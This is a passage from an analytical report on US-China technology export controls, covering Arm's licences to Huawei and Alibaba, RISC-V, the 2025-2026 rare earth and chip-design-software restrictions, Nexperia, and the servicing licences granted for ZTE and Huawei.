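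The government is now studying a narrower version. Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that it would cover fewer fields and perhaps only researchers, not master's students. Letschert hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether this is workable. She is considering whether to require universities to run their own access controls instead.

The second option looks weak after a study that her ministry commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe. *Fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, summarises the study's conclusion that universities cannot do the screening alone. Applicants can leave military research off their CVs, and some forge diplomas. Universities have little chance of detecting this if a foreign government helps. The study recommends sharing more information, including across Europe,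 and checking people more than once.

### What a chip designer buys from Arm

Governments can also restrict knowledge that companies sell. Arm designs processors but leaves other companies to make the chips. Its customers include most makers of phone processors, and it sells them two main kinds of licence.

Arm's architecture licence covers its instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Software written for Arm's instruction set will run on any processor that follows it. A company with this licence designs its own circuits to carry out the commands. Arm also licenses finished cores, the parts of processors that execute instructions. The customer receives Arm's detailed design and combines it with memory, graphics and other parts to make a complete chip.

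Customers usually pay a fee for access and then a royalty on each chip they sell. An architecture licence gives a company more independence, since it needs little from Arm once it has the specifications and can design good cores. A company that licenses finished core designs needs a new one from Arm for each generation.

### Huawei in 2019

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, used both kinds of licence. BIS added it to the Entity List in May 2019, and within a week the BBC reported that Arm had told staff to stop all work with Huawei and its subsidiaries. According to a memo the BBC had seen, Arm's designs contained technology of American origin.

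Arm is British and SoftBank, its owner at the time, is Japanese, but many of Arm's engineers work in Texas and California. US export law applies to technology from the United States wherever it is. It also covers foreign technology if controlled American technology makes up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent for exports to China. Arm stopped everything while it worked out which of its products these rules covered.

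In October 2019, after a legal review, Arm announced that its current instruction set, v8, and the next version were of British origin, so it could continue supplying them to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. No government had changed its policy, and Huawei had made no concessions. Huawei had lost about five months of support because Arm was unsure what American law required.

During the pause, Huawei could still use the several finished cores it had already received and v8, for which it said it held a permanent licence. The processor in its flagship phone of late 2020 used an Arm core announced in 2019, a generation behind the best cores in competitors' phones. The United States did far more damage in 2020 when it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped manufacturing those chips, and Huawei's valid design licence was of little use without a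 factory to make them.

### Alibaba in 2022

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, designs processors for its own data centres. In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not get Arm's fastest server cores, the Neoverse V-series. Arm had concluded that neither Britain nor the United States would approve the export.

Unlike Huawei, Alibaba was not on the Entity List. The controls applied because of the design's performance. They came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Allen and Goldston describe as the successor to CoCom. Its members unanimously agree on lists of sensitive goods and technology, and each government then licenses its own exports. Britain and the United States both control fast processor designs, so Arm needed a licence even if the design originated in Britain.

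One entry on the Wassenaar list covers the technology for a processor core that can produce more than four results per clock cycle when calculating with 64-bit numbers. The published specifications of Arm's cores suggest why this could matter:

results per cycle = number of vector units × (width of each unit in bits / 64)

A vector unit performs the same calculation on several numbers at once. The Neoverse V1 has two 256-bit units, which give eight results per cycle. The slower N2 has two 128-bit units, which give four, just within the limit. Arm did not publish its reasoning, so it may not have applied exactly this test, but the test does exclude the V1 and allow the N2. Alibaba had already built a 128-core server processor with N2 cores and could continue to use it.

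As with South Korea's purchases from Japan, the expectation of a refusal was enough to stop the trade. The effect was gradual, because Alibaba lost a future improvement while its existing servers kept running. It could respond by putting more N2 cores on each chip. This works well for jobs that a data centre can divide among many cores, but less well for scientific computing, where the V-series is strongest.

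### RISC-V as a substitute

Chinese companies can avoid Arm's instruction set by using RISC-V (pronounced "risk five"), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010. Anyone can download the RISC-V specification and build a processor from it without paying. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about trade restrictions.

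Alibaba has designed RISC-V cores since 2019 and in 2025 introduced the C930, its first for servers. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences publish the designs of their own XiangShan cores, the third generation of which is meant to roughly match the performance of Arm's N2. Even at that level, the cores would be slower than Arm's V-series.

RISC-V can replace an architecture licence more easily than it can replace a finished core. A company that switches gets the list of commands for free, but needs a large team and several years to design circuits that carry them out quickly. It also has to adapt its software. It can often translate ordinary programs automatically, but programmers have tuned much data-centre software by hand for Arm or Intel processors. Neither problem matters much for simple chips in household appliances, so RISC-V spread there first.

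Some members of Congress wanted to restrict American work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. In 2023, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed requiring Americans to get a licence for such work. In 2024, the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks.

Ordinary export controls do not apply to the specification because it is already public. The government could still restrict unpublished core designs, or forbid Americans to help improve the standard. A ban on helping might hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, since Chinese engineers would keep attending the meetings and could shape new versions to suit their own products.

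The United States had already run into this problem with Huawei. After the 2019 listing, some American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technology at international standards meetings that Huawei attended, and held back. BIS (2020) changed Huawei's listing in June of that year so that companies could share certain less sensitive technology when developing standards. Officials had decided that keeping American companies involved in writing the standards mattered more than keeping this technology from Huawei.

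### Speed, reversal and who pays

These measures hurt sooner when the target has to renew its access more often. Harbin needed MathWorks' continued cooperation and lost MATLAB within days. A chip designer needs a new core only every two or three years, so losing a licence affects its products long after the decision. Visa refusals take even longer to have an effect, because a refused student would have needed years to become an experienced researcher.

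A government can reverse any of these restrictions on paper in a day. In late May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, in the same weeks as it suspended sales of chip design software. On 11 June, Trump announced a trade deal that would let Chinese students keep attending American universities. The United States was using research access to bargain in this case, whereas the restrictions on Harbin and Alibaba were meant to deny them technology.

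People affected by research restrictions may not return when the restrictions are lifted. A student who has started a doctorate in Britain or Australia will probably finish it there. Licences are easier to restore. Huawei, for example, was still using Arm's instruction set when Arm resumed support. Restoring a licence would be harder if the customer had moved its software to RISC-V, because it would then have to pay to move back.

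The two kinds of restriction also harm different people. When the United States withholds a processor design, Arm and its customer, both large companies, bear most of the loss. China provided about a quarter of Arm's revenue at the time of its 2023 share sale, so losing the whole market would hurt it badly, but withholding one series of cores costs it much less. Restrictions on researchers deprive universities of staff and students, and put many people under suspicion who have nothing to do with chips or weapons. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most, and many who think about leaving will stay. Those who do go to China take knowledge that the United States was trying to keep.

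## Chip design software and rare earths, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, China and the United States each used licence requirements to bargain with the other. In April, China began requiring export licences for rare earth metals and magnets, and within weeks some car factories in America, Europe and Japan had stopped production. In May, the United States began requiring licences to supply chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement after about six weeks. Both governments issued broader rules that autumn, and in November suspended them for a year. In November 2026, they extended the suspensions by two months.

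### China's April licences

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to the Global Rift newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, as in a car's motor. Chipmaking machines also use rare earth magnets in the parts that position wafers. Some machines coat wafers with thin films of rare earth material knocked off a block called a sputtering target.

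On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Two days later, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 18 号* (2025), began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered the metals, their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing them. It applied to every destination, and the ministry justified it on grounds of national security and preventing weapons proliferation. Licensing meant that China could hold back shipments without announcing a ban, as Japan could in 2019.

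The Chinese exporter had to apply, and the ministry had 45 working days to decide. An application included the sales contract, a technical description and a statement from the foreign buyer about who would use the product and for what. European companies complained that officials also asked for photographs of production lines, product drawings and customers' names. The paperwork was hard to assemble because a magnet often passes through several companies before it reaches a carmaker, and each had secrets to protect.

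By early June, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications, and several European plants and production lines had shut down, according to the European car-parts association CLEPA. Ford closed its Explorer factory in Chicago for a week in May. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan late that month. China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Magnets account for very little of a car's cost, but a factory cannot finish the car without them.

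The two governments had already tried to settle the dispute in Geneva on 12 May, when they cut their tariffs on each other for 90 days and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. American officials expected magnets to flow freely again, but China kept the licence requirement, which formally applied to all countries and so, read literally, was not a measure against the United States. The day after the Geneva announcement, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Beijing said the warning undermined the agreement, and Washington accused Beijing of delaying licences.

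### The software letters

On 23 May, BIS started sending letters to the three companies that dominate the EDA software market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens, a German company that had bought an American EDA firm in 2017. BIS can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a company without publishing a rule. Cadence disclosed that it now needed a licence to supply EDA software or technology if any party to the deal was in China. Since 2022, the United States had controlled only the EDA software needed for the newest transistor design, but the letters extended control to tools for ordinary chips.

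The three companies together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market. China provided about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's.

A chip designer can keep working for a time after losing support. Most customers install EDA software on their own computers. When an engineer opens a program, a licence server inside the customer's company checks a file of digital keys, which specify which programs the company may use, how many copies it may run at once and when the permission expires. The server usually does not need to contact the software maker, so the programs keep working until the keys expire. Harbin's researchers, by contrast, had depended on MathWorks to activate MATLAB.

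A Chinese designer would immediately lose new license keys, software updates, and help from the software maker's engineers and support website. Any program running on the maker's servers could also stop at once. Other problems would appear over the following months. A chip manufacturer gives designers a process design kit, a set of files that describes its transistors and the rules a layout must follow, and tests the kit with particular versions of the EDA software. When the manufacturer revises the kit, a designer without the matching software update must keep using the old kit or risk errors. Few companies would take that risk, because a set of masks for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars.

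Customers typically buy the software for two or three years at a time. If every licence lasted three years and expiry dates were spread evenly, the share expiring during a 40-day restriction would be:

40 / (3 × 365) = 3.7 percent

After a year it would be a third, so the software restriction would have hurt Chinese companies far more if it had lasted. The magnet shortage, however, was stopping car factories within two months.

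The restriction quickly affected the American companies that sell the software. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts on 29 May and told staff in China to stop sales. Its revenue from ready-made circuit designs, such as the parts of a chip that connect it to memory, fell 8 percent in the quarter to July. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed disruption to new chip projects in China, trouble at a major manufacturing customer, and the company's own product decisions. When Synopsys reported these results in September, its shares fell about 36 percent in a day. Cadence got about 9 percent of its revenue from China in the quarter to June and about 18 percent in the next, which suggests that customers had postponed many purchases rather than cancelled them.

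### Engines, ethane and the July withdrawal

The United States put pressure on other Chinese industries at the same time. It suspended GE Aerospace's licences to supply engines to COMAC, the state-owned company that makes China's C919 airliner. COMAC had no Chinese engine ready to replace them. BIS also began requiring licences to export ethane, a gas used to make plastics, to China.

China bought nearly all its imported ethane from the United States, but it also took about half of US ethane exports, and few other countries had the terminals to receive them. Enterprise Products, a large exporter, said BIS had told the company it intended to refuse permission for three cargoes. On 25 June, BIS let tankers carry ethane to China but not unload it there. Tankers could therefore wait off the Chinese coast and deliver the gas sooner if the talks succeeded, while Chinese factories still couldn't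 get it in the meantime.

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June. By the next day, China had reportedly given temporary licences, some valid for six months, to suppliers of General Motors, Ford and Stellantis. Officials from both countries met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed that China would approve export applications that met its rules, while the United States would remove its recent restrictions. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States would lift its measures once the rare earths arrived.

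On 2 July, BIS withdrew the software letters and lifted the ethane requirement, and GE was soon able to resume engine deliveries. Synopsys told its staff in China that it expected to update its systems within three business days. China's magnet exports had recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June. Exports to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June.

The episode gave both countries reason to depend less on each other. Chinese chip designers could buy some tools from Empyrean, China's leading chip design software company, but Empyrean did not offer everything needed to design the most advanced processors. The US Defense Department agreed in July to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, but a new magnet factory under the agreement was not due to open until 2028. Neither country could replace its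 main supplier quickly, so a second round of restrictions was likely to hurt both.

### The affiliates rule and China's October controls

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. The affiliates rule, as it was known, added their shares together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would be restricted. Previously, a listed company could set up a subsidiary that American firms might legally supply until BIS listed it too. BIS presented the change as a way to close this loophole.

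On 9 October, China announced six sets of controls. They added five rare earths to the original seven and restricted some battery materials, industrial diamonds and equipment for processing rare earths. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) also required foreign companies to get Chinese permission for some exports between other countries. It covered certain foreign-made goods containing magnets or sputtering targets with Chinese rare earths, including parts for semiconductors and AI equipment.

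*商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the ministry's Chinese text, required a licence for a foreign-made item on the ministry's list if controlled Chinese material made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. One dollar of Chinese dysprosium in a thousand-dollar product would be enough. The usual American threshold for exports to China is 25 percent. China also claimed control over listed items that foreigners made with Chinese rare earth technology, a provision that closely resembles the American Foreign Direct Product Rule.

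Military buyers could expect a refusal, as could companies on China's control lists and subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by them. BIS had adopted the same ownership test ten days earlier. Materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers, were subject to case-by-case review. This gave Beijing some control over supplies to advanced chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

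Notice 62, issued the same day, also restricted servicing by requiring Chinese companies to get a licence to export technology for maintaining, repairing or upgrading rare earth production lines. The requirement extended to uncontrolled goods and services if the supplier knew they would help a foreign rare earth plant. Countries trying to replace Chinese supplies would find it harder to get help from the most experienced companies. In effect, China was protecting its chokepoint by keeping s close to one in the formula given earlier. Pottinger had proposed a similar restriction on foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers.

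Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, saw the October package partly as a response to recent American restrictions and partly as a step in completing China's own system of controls. The timing and the 50 percent test support the first explanation, while the detail of the rules supports the second, since ministries could hardly have written six technical notices in ten days. Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November.

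### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also put pressure on Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. BIS had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, so the new rule covered Nexperia automatically. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Many of these sell for a few cents, and cars use hundreds of them.

On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity to China. An Amsterdam court suspended him the following day. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption from American restrictions.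 The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, and the documents do not establish whether it did.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent around 70 percent of the chips from its European plants to China for packaging, so China could interrupt the supply without controlling the European factories. Carmakers could not switch suppliers quickly because they test and approve parts individually. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico in late October and reduced production in the United States and Canada.

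China announced on 1 November that it would consider exemptions, and within about a week some car-parts suppliers were receiving Nexperia's chips again. It later extended the exemption to exports for civilian use. On 19 November, the Dutch minister suspended his order, calling this a gesture of goodwill. But the export exemption did not restore trust between Nexperia's European and Chinese businesses. The court's suspension of Zhang remained, and the European business had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant in a dispute over payment.

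### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs. In return, China suspended its October controls. It had planned to start enforcing the rules on foreign-made goods on 1 December, so they had not yet affected any trade. The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks when it was suspended.

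The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which amounted to the "de facto removal" of controls introduced since 2023. In *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce suspended only six October 2025 notices, not the April licence requirement. A general licence can cover repeated shipments to a customer, but the Chinese government still decides who gets one.

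Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an analysis from the consultancy Scowcroft Group, reports that American buyers were still complaining of slow approvals after Trump and Xi met in May 2026. American officials said at the time that China was keeping its promises. Both accounts could be true if China approved enough licences to satisfy the agreement but made companies wait for them.

In September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that Bessent wanted time to see whether a larger agreement was possible, but that he did not promise one by the new deadline. The two governments put the extension into effect in November through separate notices.

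| Suspended measure | Original end of suspension | New end |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | November 2026 | Two months from 10 November |
| China's general ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

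*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), delays the rule without repealing it. BIS has not yet considered the public comments it received and will do so in any future rulemaking. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China announced its matching extension in a short statement on 9 November. A commerce ministry notice of 23 November separately extended the suspension of China's 2024 ban on selling gallium and the other materials.

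Some of these suspensions replace a ban with a licence requirement. Exporters can again supply the 16 American organisations that China listed in April 2025, but they must apply to the ministry each time, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China can therefore still refuse sales to these organisations. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remained in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

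The suspended rules return automatically if the governments do nothing, so the target lacks the assurance of relief that an expiring restriction would give. Both sides have to renew the agreement every few months, which keeps companies from planning their supply years ahead. The arrangement does make a threat easier to carry out, because a government can restore its controls by letting the suspension lapse.

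China's tariff commission followed the same timetable, suspending a 24 percent tariff on American goods for two more months but keeping a 10 percent tariff. It warned that it would adjust its response if Washington replaced the emergency tariffs that American courts had struck down. Mariani suggests that losing those tariff powers could tempt Trump to rely more on export controls, although China's rare earth licences make that risky.

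The truce did not stop new American controls in areas it did not cover. The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, ten days after the extension. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also affected chip factories and packaging companies, which now have fewer ways to show that advanced logic chips fall outside the strictest controls if the chip's designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week but reached no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

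### Who gave way

American officials could reasonably claim that their May restrictions had worked. Two weeks after the first software letters, China was licensing magnets for the three big American carmakers. Magnet exports to the United States rose more than sevenfold in June, and Washington removed the restrictions only after the London talks. This sequence matches Lutnick's demand that rare earths come first. On this reading, the letters successfully coerced China, and the United States kept its promise to lift the restrictions.

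However, the software restriction probably had little effect by itself. Chinese designers could keep using most of their tools, and the United States was withholding engines and ethane at the same time. Xi also wanted lower tariffs. If the letters helped, it was probably because China feared a longer restriction, which would have done more harm as software keys expired.

The other reading is that rare earths forced the United States to retreat. Factories were closing, and American officials could not replace the magnets within months. They gave up restrictions on software, engines and ethane in return for some rare earth licences. China kept the April licence requirement and could slow approvals again whenever it chose. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to hold back new technology controls on China to protect the trade talks. Nvidia's renewed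 H20 licences that month also fit this account, though Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for them.

The July withdrawal was a retreat only if the United States wanted to keep the software restriction. Officials may have imposed it only to obtain magnets, intending to give it up. The suspension of the affiliates rule is better evidence of retreat because BIS had justified the rule as a lasting fix to the Entity List. Mariani attributes the suspension to Chinese pressure over rare earths. In exchange, the United States mostly got relief from controls that China had announced after the rule. Rare earths therefore explain the autumn settlement better than American software does. The June exchange looks more like a trade in which both threats had some effect.

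According to customs figures, the United States received about 4 percent of China's magnet exports in May 2025 and 11 percent in June. June exports to the United States were more than seven times their May level, compared with about 2.4 times for all other countries. China was evidently doing more to restore supplies to American buyers than to others. But the June total combines shipments from before and after the London talks, so it cannot show whether China was responding to the May restrictions or to an American promise to remove them.

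Dated records of individual rare earth licence applications would help to separate the two explanations. If the software letters and related restrictions led China to release supplies, its approvals for American customers should have risen faster than those for similar European and Japanese customers after 23 May and before Washington offered concessions. If China's control of rare earths forced Washington to retreat, American officials should have decided on those concessions while China was still withholding approvals. Their internal records would also show whether they had meant the software restriction to be temporary when they imposed it.

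CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the November 2026 chip rule as a test of the truce. If China delays rare earth licences for American buyers but not for others, and the United States then relaxes the rule, the case that China has leverage will be stronger. If licences continue at their usual pace, Beijing may be less free to restrict rare earths than the events of 2025 suggested, or it may be saving the threat for the negotiations due by 10 January.

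## Maintenance and software updates for ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018, the United States cut off American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019, it did much the same to ZTE's larger rival, Huawei, by adding it to the Entity List. In both cases, it temporarily allowed repairs and software updates for products that customers already had. These customers included small phone companies in rural America, which would have struggled to keep their networks running safely without support. ZTE regained its American suppliers after three months by accepting the government's terms, but Huawei is still on the Entity List.

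### ZTE's unpunished employees

For years, ZTE had sold network equipment containing American parts to Iran, in breach of a US embargo, and had also shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017, it admitted 380 violations, 96 of which concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation, and agreed to penalties totalling $1.19 billion. ZTE had set up a team of employees to destroy or hide records, and had threatened each of them with a penalty of about $150,000 for revealing this work. BIS suspended $300 million of the penalties and a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, on condition that the company committed no further violations.

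ZTE also told the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or would soon discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the scheme. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS was not persuaded because ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. It activated the ban on 15 April 2018 in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

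A denial order is harsher than a place on the Entity List, which still lets suppliers apply for licences. The order against ZTE barred the company from applying for or using any licence, and barred everyone else from sending it anything covered by US export rules. It also banned servicing, defined as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". Nobody could service American equipment that ZTE owned, or use American parts and software to service its other equipment.

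The ban also affected products that ZTE had already sold. Phone companies and phone owners relied on ZTE for updates, which included some software from American companies. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order stopped updates and patches for existing networks and handsets.

American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In early May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Most of its components came from elsewhere, but it could not sell phones without processors, and redesigning its products around other chips would have taken far longer than a month.

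### Terms that ZTE could meet

On 13 May, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast", because China had lost too many jobs. He did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

In June, ZTE signed BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*. It agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. It could lose the escrowed money if it broke the rules again. With the $361 million ZTE had already paid, this brought BIS's penalty to $1.761 billion. Within 30 days, ZTE also had to replace its entire board and dismiss every executive at or above senior vice president.

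The agreement gave BIS unusual access to a foreign company. For ten years, ZTE would pay for a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS, who would have at least six staff and report to both BIS and ZTE's management. That August, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that it had chosen Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor. ZTE also agreed to let American officials check how it used American goods in China, outside the two governments' usual arrangement for such visits.

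In return, BIS committed in writing to lift the ban once ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account. In the earlier formula, q was close to one. ZTE had to give up a great deal, but it would probably have gone out of business otherwise.

BIS restored some servicing before it lifted the ban on ZTE. Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Authorizes Limited Transactions with ZTE* describes a temporary authorisation that ran from 2 July to 1 August 2018. By 2 July, ZTE had gone 78 days without American patches. The authorisation let companies support existing ZTE networks and equipment under contracts signed by 15 April (Tomás, 2018, *U.S government allows ZTE to partially resume business activities*). It also covered updates for phones already on the market.

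ZTE made the escrow deposit on 13 July, and BIS lifted the ban shortly afterwards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). The company lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 but was profitable again in 2019.

Many members of Congress thought the settlement failed to address the main problem. They cited intelligence warnings that ZTE's equipment was a security threat, and a fine would not make the equipment safer. The Express Tribune reported that the Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the deal through the annual defence bill. Congress dropped that provision from the final bill and instead barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's and Huawei's equipment. The settlement did fit the ban's original purpose of punishing ZTE for lying and making it obey export rules. But Trump's appeal to Chinese jobs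 suggested that a foreign leader could bargain over the punishment, which may have weakened the warning to other companies.

### What Huawei's temporary licence allowed

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It cited an American indictment that accused Huawei of violating US law and obstructing investigators, charges that Huawei denied. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) explained that American chips, software and other components for Huawei now needed licences, and that applications would face a presumption of denial. Suppliers reacted within days, including some, such as Arm, that were unsure whether the rules covered them.

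This time, the exception for servicing came almost immediately. On 20 May, BIS issued a temporary general licence, which let any company carry out certain kinds of transaction without applying. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) covered four activities:

- maintaining and updating networks and equipment already in operation, under contracts signed by 16 May 2019
- servicing and updating Huawei handsets that were on sale by that date
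- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies

New products remained subject to the full restrictions. In August 2019, BIS clarified that updates to old products could fix bugs and close security holes, but could not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software or equipment. It extended the provision for handsets to tablets, watches and home internet equipment, and removed the provision for 5G standards. BIS said existing rules on published information were enough for standards work, but it had to revisit the issue in 2020.

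The August revision also stopped Huawei from using the licence to maintain its own business. Support had to go to a network serving another company's customers. BIS gave semiconductor production equipment as an example of what the licence did not cover. Before each type of shipment, Huawei had to certify in writing what it would use the items for. For network equipment, it also had to prove it had signed a contract with the customer before the deadline.

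BIS extended the licence five times, most recently in a notice of May 2020.

| Stage | Start | Expiry | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence | 20 May 2019 | 19 August 2019 | 91 days |
| First extension | 19 August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | 91 days |
| Second extension | 18 November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | 90 days |
| Third extension | 16 February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 45 days |
| Fourth extension | 1 April 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 44 days |
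| Fifth extension | 15 May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 90 days |

The two short extensions suggested that the licence was coming to an end. Akin Gump's *Commerce Offers 15-Day Comment Period on Huawei TGL and Extends Validity* (2020) noted that BIS had already signalled that it intended to let the licence expire. BIS did so in August 2020, after about 15 months, and made permanent only the permission to tell Huawei about security flaws.

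### Rural carriers and unpatched phones

The licence mainly protected people who had bought Huawei's products. When BIS extended it in November 2019, the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said this would let carriers keep serving customers in "some of the most remote areas of the United States" (quoted in Tzinova, 2019, *Commerce Department Extends the Temporary General License for Huawei*). The carriers had often chosen Huawei because it was cheap, and they could not afford to replace whole networks quickly. Their trade association estimated that up to a quarter of rural carriers used Huawei equipment.

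The government also wanted those carriers to stop using Huawei equipment. In March 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) said the licence was meant to give companies time to find other suppliers. A telecoms regulator had already banned carriers from spending federal subsidies on the company's equipment, and Congress had authorised $1 billion to help them replace it.

BIS asked for public comments before letting the licence expire, and summarised them in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). All 13 companies and trade associations that responded wanted to keep the licence. The other 12 comments came from individuals and anonymous writers, who strongly criticised Huawei, the Chinese government or the licence and called for BIS to remove the licence immediately. Several companies asked BIS to extend the licence to newer equipment, but BIS refused because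 that would have given customers less reason to switch away from Huawei.

The companies' best argument was that phones without updates are a security risk. An unpatched flaw can expose the owner's data and let an attacker reach other people on the network. One commenter warned that cutting off updates to millions of phones would create "an enormous gap in security". Fixing a flaw often requires the phone maker, the network operator and the developer of the operating system to cooperate, so American companies could not always protect their own customers without dealing with Huawei.

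BIS accepted only part of this argument. After August 2020, an American researcher could still tell Huawei about a flaw without a licence, but an American company generally needed one to send Huawei the software that would fix it. Once Huawei knew about a flaw, it could write many fixes itself or use published source code, which export rules do not cover. The compromise was reasonable for phones, but it helped little with faults in American components that Huawei did not fully understand.

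Rural carriers could still operate their Huawei equipment after the licence expired because the Entity List restricts exports to Huawei, not purchases from it. Their programme to replace the equipment took much longer than 15 months. Many carriers had still not finished in December 2024, when Congress raised the funding to almost $5 billion.

Short extensions made it hard for the carriers to plan, and BIS eventually acknowledged that they created "unneeded burdens" for companies and the government. The short extensions also encouraged customers to leave Huawei, much as annual approvals discourage investment in Samsung's Chinese factories, but in Huawei's case this was the government's stated aim.

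These reasons for allowing maintenance apply less well to chipmaking. If an American company stops sending patches to Huawei, much of the harm falls on phone owners and carriers, whereas if a toolmaker stops servicing a Chinese company's scanner, the harm falls first on the company the restriction targets. Governments may still want exceptions for foreign-owned factories in China or for safety repairs, but they have less reason to exempt maintenance in general.

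### Two Huawei phones

Huawei launched the P30 Pro in March 2019 and the Mate 30 Pro that September. Both used Android, the operating system Google develops. Anyone can use Android's core source code, but Google separately licenses its app store, maps and other services, including software that many third-party apps depend on.

| | P30 Pro | Mate 30 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| On sale before the listing | Yes | No |
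| Android's public source code and security fixes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's app store and other apps, already installed | Yes | No |
| Controlled American software for repairs and patches, until August 2020 | Yes, under the temporary licence | Only with an individual licence |
| The same software after August 2020 | Only with an individual licence | Only with an individual licence |

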